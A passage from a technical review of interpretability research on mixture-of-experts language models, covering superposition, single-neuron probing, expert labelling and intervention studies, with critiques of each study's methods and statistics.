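Shabalin and Piotrowski's results cast some doubt on whether this detour is always worthwhile. They examined 13 openly available transcoders for dense models and compared each feature's input and output directions with those of the layer's own gated neurons, split by sign. In the later layers, features that closely matched a single neuron typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The other features were less stable. When they trained two 32,000-feature transcoders that differed only in their random starting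 values, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million features each, only 22,000 appeared in both.

They also replaced a layer with its own strongest neurons, followed by one trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's raw output more accurately. Transcoders were clearly better at detecting specific phrases. For 76% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself, while single neurons almost never did. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

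Two of their case studies suggest that gated neurons can have functions that are easy to interpret. In Gemma 3 4B, they found eight transcoder features that peak at specific character positions within a line. Seven of these tracked a single neuron, a transformer's version of the 2015 line counter. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the transcoder features that match a known group of neurons for addition. Removing these features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

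## Are the neurons inside experts easier to interpret than those of dense models?

Neurons in a dense layer share concepts because sharing saves computation. Every neuron runs on every token, even one reserved for a concept that appears once in 10,000 tokens, so training tends to pack several rare concepts into the same neurons despite some interference. A neuron inside an expert uses computation only when that expert runs. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, argue that this makes it practical for an MoE model to have dedicated neurons that are rarely active. They also argue on geometric grounds that a feature competes for space only with the other features that go to the same expert, as the earlier example of dosages, code and Portuguese illustrated.

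Neither reason guarantees clean neurons. In a balanced layer that runs eight of 128 experts, each expert runs on one token in 16. Even if every token with the rare concept goes to the same expert, the concept appears in only one of every 625 tokens it processes. A dedicated neuron would still be idle nearly all the time that the expert runs, so the pressure to share neurons is 16 times weaker but not gone. The geometric reason holds only if the router separates the features.

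### Toy models with known features

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the argument on an extension of a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced for dense networks in 2022. Its input is a list of n numbers, one per feature, so the researchers know all the features in advance. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to rebuild it:

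h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. Its length is near 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and near 0 if it does not store it. Routing works as in an MoE layer, with k of the E experts active for each input. Training minimises the squared error, which can weight some features more than others.

To measure how much room a feature has to itself, the researchers use its dimensionality,

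Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. The value is 0 for a feature that the expert ignores and 1 for a fully stored feature that overlaps with no other. In the earlier two-neuron layer, Portuguese lies halfway between dosages and code. Treating all three as vectors of length 1, the denominator for dosages is 1 + 0 + 0.5, so D is 0.67. Portuguese overlaps with both of the others and has D = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.5. If a router sends Portuguese to another expert, dosages and code both have D = 1.

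In a small comparison with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten of them, and a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense model. In the mixture, features sometimes interfered within an expert but never across experts, because only one expert ran at a time.

For larger models Chaudhari and colleagues count features per dimension:

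(1/k) · Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m, summing over the experts

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of expert e's matrix, roughly the number of features it stores, and pₑ describes how much the router uses that expert. A result above 1 means superposition. The two-neuron layer with three features scores 3/2 = 1.5.

They applied this measure to four models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total:

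| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 (no experts) | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts rose. The dense model also reconstructed its inputs better. Its loss was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 lower at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed for mixtures with more experts. So at equal total size, the mixtures avoided superposition largely by storing fewer features. Real MoE models may not have to give up as many features, because they usually have more total parameters than dense models that need the same computation.

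These results support sparse routing less strongly than they first appear to. Routing sparsity hardly changes between the three mixtures, so the comparison shows the effect of dividing the same dimensions among more experts, not of running a smaller share of them. The formula is also ambiguous, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, while the weights add up to 1. For 20 equally used experts, with five active at a time and each storing one feature in its single dimension, the measure correctly gives 1 if pₑ is the probability (0.25), but 0.2 if it is the weight (0.05). Since k rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three mixtures, using the weights would make the measure decline even if superposition stayed the same.

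Other experiments in the paper vary the routing sparsity by keeping one expert active while raising the number of experts from one to two or three. Most of the experts showed less superposition. But those models had only two or three features, and each additional expert added dimensions. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, the mixture has a dimension for every feature, while the dense model it is compared with has one dimension for both.

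Even mixtures with as many dimensions as features did not always represent features cleanly. In a further test, the researchers trained 100 mixtures, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. With ordinary random starting values, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition, and another 387 represented only one. When the researchers started the router with a separate set of features for each expert, the number with no clean feature fell to 335. Routing is hard here because the toy features occur independently of one another, so a single input can contain features that belong in different experts, but only one expert runs.

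Chaudhari and colleagues call a model more monosemantic when it has less superposition, which does not mean that each neuron stands for one feature. Suppose an expert with two neurons stores dosages along (0.71, 0.71) and code along (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so both features have D = 1 and there is no superposition. Yet the first neuron responds equally to dosages and code, so a researcher who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic.

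Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has no attention, performs a single computation and uses synthetic data. They say it is uncertain whether their findings transfer to real MoE architectures, and that their methods do not scale naturally to larger models. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from a different kind of measurement.

### Probing for single neurons

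Herbst and colleagues looked for such evidence in existing language models with k-sparse probing, a method that they take from Gurnee and colleagues (2023). A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they encode a concept. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons. (This k has nothing to do with the number of active experts.)

The method starts with tokens that have a property, such as being inside a LaTeX formula, and tokens that do not. For each neuron j, the researchers compute the difference between its average activations on the two groups:

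aⱼ = | average of hⱼ with the property − average of hⱼ without it |

They keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on those alone. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the property) and recall (the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If one neuron is enough to detect the concept, the score is high at k = 1 and hardly rises as k grows. If the model spreads the concept over many neurons, the score starts low and climbs.

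Herbst and colleagues applied this method to six MoE and six dense models, using 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 related to LaTeX, 20 related to program code and ten simple text properties. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the property, and used three quarters for training and the rest for testing. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best result for each concept. Most comparisons match models by the number of parameters active per token, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B.

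The MoE models outperformed the dense models in every pairing and in all four categories of concepts, with the widest gap at k = 1. The best single neuron in an expert often had a nearly perfect F1 score, while the dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores and varied more from concept to concept. The researchers conclude that expert neurons are less polysemantic, and they use this to justify treating whole experts as units that people can label.

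Herbst and colleagues tested whether MoE neurons are easier to interpret only because MoE models have more parameters in total. They compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all seven billion. The MoE model's neurons were still clearly easier to interpret. The researchers take this as strong evidence that sparse routing, not capacity, causes the difference.

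They also report that the MoE models with sparser routing tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, with a routing sparsity of 0.25, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing sparsity is about 0.06. If that trend continued, developers' move towards sparser routing for efficiency would also make models easier to interpret.

### How much of the gap comes from the method?

Picking the best layer is reasonable in itself. Herbst and colleagues want the upper limit for each architecture, so that a poor choice of layer does not decide the result. But the search covers far more candidates in an MoE model, as a count from the model sizes in their appendix shows:

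| MoE model | Experts searched | Neurons | Dense model | Layers searched | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1.0 million | OLMo-7B | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4.7 million | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 3.7 million | Pythia-12B | 36 | 0.74 million |

A model with more candidates is more likely to contain a good detector. This helps anyone looking for one, but it does not show that a typical expert neuron is cleaner. The OLMo comparison doesn't settle this either, because it roughly equalises total parameters but still leaves the MoE model with three times as many neurons and 32 times as many components to choose from.

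Luck also plays a larger role when more components are searched. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best expert, so they seem to have chosen it using the same scores that they report. If the best neuron in every component of both Qwen3 models classified 85% of tokens correctly, the luckiest of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, each with 1,250 test tokens, would score about 87%. Experts have much smaller test sets because the researchers keep only the tokens that the router sent to each expert. With even routing, that is one token in 16, or about 78 test tokens per expert, and the luckiest of 6,144 experts would typically score about 97%. This is not an estimate of the error in the published scores, because real experts are neither equally good nor independent, but it shows that a ten-point gap can arise between models whose neurons are equally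 good.

The token filter can also inflate F1 scores. Herbst and colleagues justify it as a way to measure what the expert represents about the tokens it processes, and they acknowledge that the router has already done some coarse sorting. But this sorting changes the proportion of tokens with the property, and F1 depends heavily on that proportion. On a balanced set, a probe that labels every token positive has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are inside formulas, the same probe scores 0.95. Choosing the expert with the highest score will tend to favour experts with such lopsided samples, where the router has done most of the classification and the neuron may add little.

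The paper's main text and its appendices on the probing method don't describe a control for any of this. They report no search over equally many groups of dense neurons, no test with shuffled labels, and no class proportions after filtering. Such controls are feasible. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of neurons that help detect factual errors, compared its chosen neurons with 250 random draws from the same layers. The chosen neurons had the clearest advantage when the probe used very few of them, and larger random sets recovered part of the same signal.

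An analysis in the appendix partly addresses the worry about luck. For each concept and layer, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts that scored within 95% of the best one, and in some models the plotted counts reach several dozen. A single lucky expert could not produce such counts, though lopsided samples could. The counts also make the finding less convenient for inspection, because a person who monitors one excellent neuron sees only the tokens that pass through its expert and would need detectors in many other experts to catch the rest.

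A high score at k = 1 also shows only that some neuron detects the concept, not that the neuron is monosemantic, which would require it to respond to nothing else. For example, a neuron that fires both inside LaTeX formulas and on recipes could get a perfect score on the LaTeX probes, because they use scientific papers, which contain few recipes. Single-neuron probes therefore cannot establish the claim in Herbst and colleagues' lay summary that units in MoE models "tend to respond to one concept at a time". The problem may be worse inside an expert if, as *RouterInterp* proposes, each expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. The tokens that reach the expert would then fall into a few very different groups, and a neuron could distinguish these groups without being specific to the concept.

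The choice of concepts also limits the result. The ten text properties include whether a token begins with a capital letter, contains a digit or consists only of digits, all of which are visible in the token itself. The code and LaTeX concepts, such as being in a comment or a subscript, come from pattern-matching rules, and individual LSTM cells already tracked comments and quotation marks in 2015. Identifying parts of speech requires more context, but none of the 58 concepts resembles an intention to deceive or knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. Such concepts may be spread over many neurons even in a model with a dedicated neuron for digits.

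The least secure finding is that neurons get cleaner as routing gets sparser. All the average F1 scores in the plot lie between 0.90 and 1.00, and Mixtral is the only model with a ratio of 0.25. Mixtral comes from a different developer than Qwen3, its experts are almost 19 times as wide (14,336 neurons against 768), and it was the only model run at reduced 8-bit precision. Sparser models also tend to have more experts to search and always have fewer test tokens per expert, so selection and luck alone would push the scores in the direction of the trend. One version of the paper calls polysemanticity "a direct function" of routing sparsity, while a copy on the researchers' university website describes "a systematic relationship" between the two.

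Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they expect some superposition to remain within experts and perhaps between them. They lacked the computing resources to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but expect the findings to hold for those models because their routing is similarly sparse.

### Models trained on the same data

The released models in these comparisons differ in training as well as architecture. Two smaller studies remove the training difference by training a dense model and an MoE model on the same text, but neither probes the neurons inside the experts.

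*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) trained a dense model and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on a billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with a single list of features, to compare the outputs of their third layers. Each feature has one direction in each model, and it belongs mainly to the dense model if its direction is long there and very short in the MoE model. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 mainly to the MoE model.

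The researchers infer that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialised features, but their data fit that reading poorly. Specialised features should normally be active on fewer tokens, yet the features found only in the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, and those found only in the dense model were active less often. The researchers leave examining which texts activate the features to future work. They also had to retune the penalties that separate shared from exclusive features, because the previously recommended values worked badly for two independently trained models. The feature counts may partly reflect the penalties they chose.

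A result that points the other way comes from Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. They trained 19-layer models on ten billion tokens of science and code, mainly to test a new design in which each expert writes to its own part of the output. Their baselines were a dense model and a standard MoE model that runs 38 of 768 tiny experts for each token, a ratio of 0.05. The researchers examined the 768 numbers, or coordinates, that each layer adds to the residual stream. A language model read 20 passages that strongly activated a coordinate, wrote a description and rated how well it fitted 20 further passages. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit almost anything, so the researchers corrected the average rating r (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the rating q that a description of some other coordinate received on the same passages:

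specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

With r = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the specificity is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Over 1,900 coordinates per model, specificity averaged 0.375 in the dense model and 0.268 in the standard MoE model. The MoE model had a lower language-modeling loss (2.22 against 2.45), but it also had 3.5 times as many parameters.

This does not directly contradict the probing results, because Mankash and colleagues measured a layer's summed output, not the neurons that produce it. The selected experts all write to the same coordinates. If a neuron in one expert adds (1, 0) for dosages and a neuron in another adds (1, 0) for Portuguese, each neuron responds to one concept, but the first output coordinate responds to both. A small experiment with 32 known hidden causes supports this explanation. The standard MoE model's choice of experts carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause, out of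 a possible 3.47, so its router had separated the causes well. Its outputs still mixed the causes more than those of the new design, in which experts cannot write to the same coordinates.

This means that clean neurons inside the experts, if they exist, would not make the residual stream easier to interpret, and every later layer takes its input from it. Mankash and colleagues have released their dense and standard MoE models, so other researchers could run single-neuron probes on two models trained on the same data and add the controls that the earlier comparison lacks. But the experts in that MoE model have only eight neurons each, so the results might not hold for models with experts a hundred times as wide.

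## What does an individual expert do?

Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million neurons in its experts but only 6,144 experts. If every expert did one job, a person could read a short label for each in a few days. But if experts do many unrelated jobs, such labels would be misleading, and switching off an expert because of its label would also disable abilities that the label leaves out.

Researchers have proposed four answers. Suppose the router sends the word "cell" in a biology paper to expert 17. The expert may specialize in a broad subject, in which case it should also run on "enzyme" and "mitosis". It may respond to the token itself, in which case it should run just as readily on "cell" in a novel about a prison cell. It may perform a narrow task, such as completing technical compounds like "cell membrane". Or it may handle several unrelated things, such as biology, chess openings and Turkish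 suffixes. This one observation fits all four answers, so distinguishing between them requires examining what else the expert does.

### Subjects or tokens

In 2024, the developers of two models reached different conclusions about whether experts specialise by subject. Mixtral's developers counted what share of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a large text collection with labelled sources such as scientific papers, code and medical abstracts. *RouterInterp* reports that they were surprised to find no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic", and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than subject. Herbst and colleagues cite the work of OLMoE's developers for the claim that experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or coding. Both findings could be right, since Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and OLMoE has 64.

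Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, the researchers behind *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral count on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They ran about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through the model and computed a preference for each expert and source:

preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

If code makes up 10% of the text and 30% of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for code is 3. Experts devoted to single sources would produce many values near 0 and a few far above 1. A few experts strongly preferred certain sources, such as code or scientific papers, but most values were close to 1. This is evidence against specialization by source, but weaker evidence against specialization by subject, because medical text, for example, also appears on ordinary web pages.

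The same researchers tested how far the token alone determines the routing. For each token in the vocabulary, they counted which experts processed it most often, then predicted those experts for new text. These predictions had an F1 score of 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Predicting that every expert runs on every token would score about 0.22. Adding the previous token raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.36, while a classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 0.74 and 0.73. The token alone therefore accounts for a good part of the routing in OLMoE but much less in gpt-oss-20b.

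### Labelling experts by their strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues argue that both sides of the 2024 dispute missed the right level of detail, and that experts perform narrow tasks. Their single-neuron probes had convinced them that expert neurons are fairly clean, so they moved on to labelling whole experts. For each expert, they ranked passages of text by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, not by its router weight alone:

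score of a passage = largest gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ among its tokens x

In the earlier four-expert example, the contributions of experts 1 and 2 have sizes of 0.73 and 0.54.

The researchers took 32-token passages from the Pile, two million tokens in all, and kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote a one-sentence label for each expert after seeing 20 of these passages and the three next tokens that the expert's output promoted most. The researchers found those tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the matrix that the model under study uses to score possible next tokens. Gemini then received the label, ten other passages from the expert's top 40 and ten passages on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which passages the label fitted.

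They labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 scored above 0.9. The test used ten passages of each kind, so a judge that accepted every passage would score 0.67.

Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer has a label with a perfect score: "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers." In LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, every opening brace needs a closing one. The router sends this expert variables, commands and punctuation from dense formulas. Its contributions are largest on single letters such as C or k, often with an index, where they promote closing braces. The expert works almost entirely inside mathematical text, but it appears to track the formula's structure and contribute little of its content.

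Other labels are harder to tell apart from subjects. One OLMoE expert promotes words typical of patents and legal documents, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues sort the roles into four groups: word fragments, syntax, domain knowledge and formatting. Their own scheme therefore allows for subject experts.

One of their failed labels was too narrow. For an expert that runs before verbs, the language model wrote a label about verbs of achievement because the examples included "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail". The judge then rejected valid passages with ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Every passage it accepted was correct, but it found only one in ten of the valid ones, for an F1 score of 0.18. Many successful labels, however, are too vague to tell experts apart. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 12 of the 64 labels begin with "Mid-word",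 followed by some variation on fragments of names and technical terms.

### From descriptions to effects

A label can accurately describe the text an expert runs on and still be wrong about the expert's effect on the output. To check for this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had the language model write 20 short texts for each expert from its label alone. Each text has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They checked the texts by hand, ran them through OLMoE and ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

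In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the first eight. On control texts, which the language model had written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts on each token, so with even routing an arbitrary expert would go unselected on 87.5% of tokens anyway (somewhat less if a trigger spans several tokens). The matched texts are more informative, because an arbitrary expert would run on only about one trigger in eight. But ranking among the first eight requires little more than being selected, since the other 56 experts contribute nothing. The researchers also did not switch any expert off in this test, so it cannot show that the model needs the expert to predict the target.

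They also compared experts without using labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into k clusters of tokens with similar output vectors, with k between 10 and 5,000. P is the distribution of one expert's tokens over the clusters and Q is the average distribution in its layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

S = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c) / M(c)), summing over the clusters c

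Herbst and colleagues computed two scores for each expert, an input score from the tokens the router sends to it and an output score from the tokens it promotes. Each score, S, is 0 if the expert matches its layer's average and 1 if it has no overlap with that average. If all of an expert's tokens fall in a cluster that holds half of the layer's tokens, S is 0.31. If the cluster holds only a tenth of the layer's tokens, S is 0.76. Herbst and colleagues then subtracted from both scores the score that a random sample of the same size would produce.

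In OLMoE, the input score rises in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle ones. The output score climbs steeply in the last layers, above all at k = 5,000. Three of the labelled experts have quite different profiles:

| OLMoE expert | Topic of the label | Label F1 | Input score, k = 10 and 5,000 | Output score, k = 10 and 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX formulas | 1.00 | 0.012, 0.065 | 0.049, 0.349 |
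| Layer 14, expert 59 | Rules of role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.028, 0.102 | 0.106, 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.112, 0.176 | 0.033, 0.130 |

The higher output scores at k = 5,000 do not show that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than specialise in subjects, although Herbst and colleagues take them as evidence of this. Splitting a cluster can raise the score but never lower it, so almost any specialised expert will score higher with finer clusters. The coarse clusters also don't correspond to subjects. One of the ten clusters at k = 10 consists of word stems and verbs such as "analys" and "walked", and economics and computing get their own clusters only at k = 1,000. An expert that specialised only in economics would therefore also score low with coarse clusters and high with fine ones. The role-playing expert has this profile, and its label names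 a subject.

Expert 60 in the table has a high-scoring label that probably misdescribes its function. In their own case study, the researchers found that the expert runs on fragments such as "iy", "az" and "uru" and promotes other fragments that look similar. Such fragments are common in transliterated names, which explains the label's score. But one of the expert's top passages comes from the terms of use of the website GuruFocus, and the expert seems to respond to spelling rather than to geography or culture.

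### Bundles of unrelated features

Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so many of them have to share an expert. Those that share could be similar, which would give each expert a coherent subject, or dissimilar. *RouterInterp* calls the second possibility the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis and offers two arguments for it.

An expert may handle unrelated topics because features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference. Spices and C++ compiler instructions, for example, almost never appear in the same passage, so a router can send both to one expert. Anatomy and diseases often appear together, so they are more likely to interfere, but they may also need similar processing, and an expert that handled both could reuse the same computation. The researchers leave open whether experts group inputs by the processing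 they need.

Their other argument is about load balancing. If a training batch covers only a few subjects and the developer penalises uneven use of experts within that batch, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. The earlier Python file, which incurred the full penalty when it went to a single expert, is an extreme case. But the argument depends on small batches. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument is weak for OLMoE unless its developers computed the penalty over much smaller groups of text. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

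To test the hypothesis, the researchers looked for the features that cause the router to choose an expert. For each token they computed the expert's margin,

mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ

where hᵢ is the expert's logit and τᵢ is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. With the logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k = 2, expert 2 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, while expert 3 has a margin of 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9 and does not run. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much the margin would shrink without each sparse-autoencoder feature. They gave preference to features that support an expert specifically on the tokens it receives, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

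They took the 20 strongest features of each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If experts held single subjects, an expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average:

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but far less than they would if each specialized in a single subject.

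The two reference values are imperfect. A medical expert might well have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital procedures, so a value of one is a strict standard for a subject expert. The value of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it, bringing the real experts closer to chance. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also scatter related features that several experts respond to. Even with these caveats, 11 clusters don't look like one subject, but it is uncertain exactly how far the experts are from either extreme.

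The researchers then had a language model write a fuller explanation of each expert. They gave the model passages for each of the expert's 45 strongest features, including some where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. The explanation for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and other formal notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Someone who read only the passages about bruises would not guess the other categories.

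A second language model used each explanation to predict which new passages contained tokens routed to the expert. The average F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. (The abstract of the conference version of *RouterInterp* reports a gain of 57% on gpt-oss-20b, while the later version reports about 65%.) These explanations are better than the alternatives but still unreliable. In one set of runs on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47, so on average more than half of the passages flagged for an expert contained no tokens routed to it.

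### Why the scores disagree

*RouterInterp* also applied its own test to the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. On OLMoE, where most labels had scored above 0.8 in the original test, the average was 0.31. Almost a fifth of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

The two tests differ mainly in which passages they use. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages of 32 tokens, and an OLMoE expert that runs on one token in eight will be active somewhere in nearly all of them. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label on the 40 passages with the expert's strongest contributions, or about one in 1,560. The *RouterInterp* test counts any passage in which the router selects the expert for at least one token, however small the contribution. The LaTeX expert could match its label whenever its output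 is large, yet run mostly on other tokens, where it contributes little. Its label would then accurately describe its strongest outputs but be useless for predicting when the router selects it.

The F1 score also depends on the mix of passages. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the passages that belong to an expert and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. With ten passages of each kind, it correctly accepts nine and wrongly accepts one, for an F1 score of 0.90. The *RouterInterp* test has 15 passages that belong to the expert and 85 that do not. With the same error rates, the judge would correctly accept 13.5 passages on average and wrongly accept 8.5, and its F1 score would fall to 0.73. The *RouterInterp* judge is also stricter, because it requires the context to match and does not accept overlap in wording alone.

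The right test depends on the purpose. An expert's strongest outputs show what it contributes when it matters most, but reading a routing log or switching the expert off for all inputs requires knowing about every token it processes.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers have been looking for subjects in units that are too large. They measured individual neurons with Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), which combines a neuron's activation a, its expert's routing weight g and the length of the neuron's output vector:

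importance = ‖w_out‖ · √( Σ (g · a)² ), summing over all tokens of a text sample

For each of six models, the researchers collected mathematical, medical, code, chat and Chinese text and split each group in half. In every layer, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for each sample. A neuron ranks high only if its expert runs and the neuron then adds a lot to the residual stream.

Selections from two halves of the same group overlapped by 58–74%, while selections from different groups overlapped by 15–24%. Two random selections would overlap by about 6%. A layer of OLMoE's size has 65,536 neurons in its experts, and each selection contains 4,096 of them. Two samples of mathematics would share roughly 2,400 to 3,000 of the selected neurons, and mathematics and medicine would share roughly 600 to 1,000.

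Part of this overlap could come from the router alone, since two samples of mathematics will use many of the same experts. The researchers therefore calculated how much overlap there would be if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, picked at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples also share particular neurons within the experts.

The selected neurons are concentrated in certain experts but do not fill them. For each group, the researchers took the neurons that ranked high for that group alone and identified the experts that held a disproportionate number of them. These experts made up 13–23% of a layer and held 66–83% of the group's exclusive neurons, but they also contained neurons for other groups and processed other kinds of text. On new text, the router favoured these experts for their own group, raising their share of the routing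 by 4 to 26 percentage points. This accounts for both findings from 2024. Experts lean towards some subjects enough for researchers to detect it in the routing, but they are too mixed for clear boundaries to appear between them.

The groups reflect task format as well as subject matter. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form tasks on the same subject or in the same language, the selected neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, versus more than 60% within one format. A set of "medical" neurons found with multiple-choice questions may therefore include some neurons for the multiple-choice format.

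### What happens when someone intervenes

The evidence so far comes mostly from observing models as they run. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, instead intervened in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They looked for experts that run often on mathematical text and receive more tokens that are important to the prediction than unimportant ones. In each model, they tripled the router's weight for the top-ranked expert and tested the model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice benchmark. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

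The researchers conclude that every model contains at least one expert for mathematics. But their ranking uses only mathematical text, so an expert that was just as active on law could rank first. The improvement shows that the expert can help with mathematics, but not that it is specific to mathematics. Comparing the expert with randomly chosen ones, and with its own effect on law questions, would test the claim more directly.

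The evidence is stronger for languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, compared routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B across ten languages, using a reading test with versions of the same content in each. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominated its routing frequency. Such experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle ones. The researchers then blocked them and gave the model mathematical word problems:

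| Language | No intervention | Early layers blocked | Middle layers blocked | Late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Spanish | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Performance in Spanish hardly dropped, which fits the finding that Spanish and similar well-resourced languages have few exclusive experts and mostly use shared ones. Blocking experts that were exclusive to other languages made little difference. Chen and colleagues therefore have an intervention that damages the predicted ability and a control that mostly leaves it intact, which the label tests lack.

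"Exclusive" still means exclusive among ten languages on one type of text. The Swahili experts may also process chemical formulas or Python, which the comparison did not include. *RouterInterp* makes the same objection to reports of experts for code, for particular languages and for refusing harmful requests. Such studies show that an expert is involved in one function, but not that it has no others.

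### What an auditor may infer from a label

A well-tested label shows only that, when the expert makes its largest contributions, the text usually fits the label's description and the expert promotes certain kinds of next tokens. This is still useful. If the model began to produce formulas with missing braces, an engineer would know to check the LaTeX expert first.

An auditor can't learn from the label what else the expert does. Someone who deleted the gpt-oss expert that responds to diodes might also damage the model's handling of injuries and brand names. The auditor also can't assume that all text of the labeled kind goes to that expert, since Zhou and colleagues found each subject's neurons spread over many experts. Deleting one expert may therefore damage unrelated abilities while leaving part of the targeted one intact.

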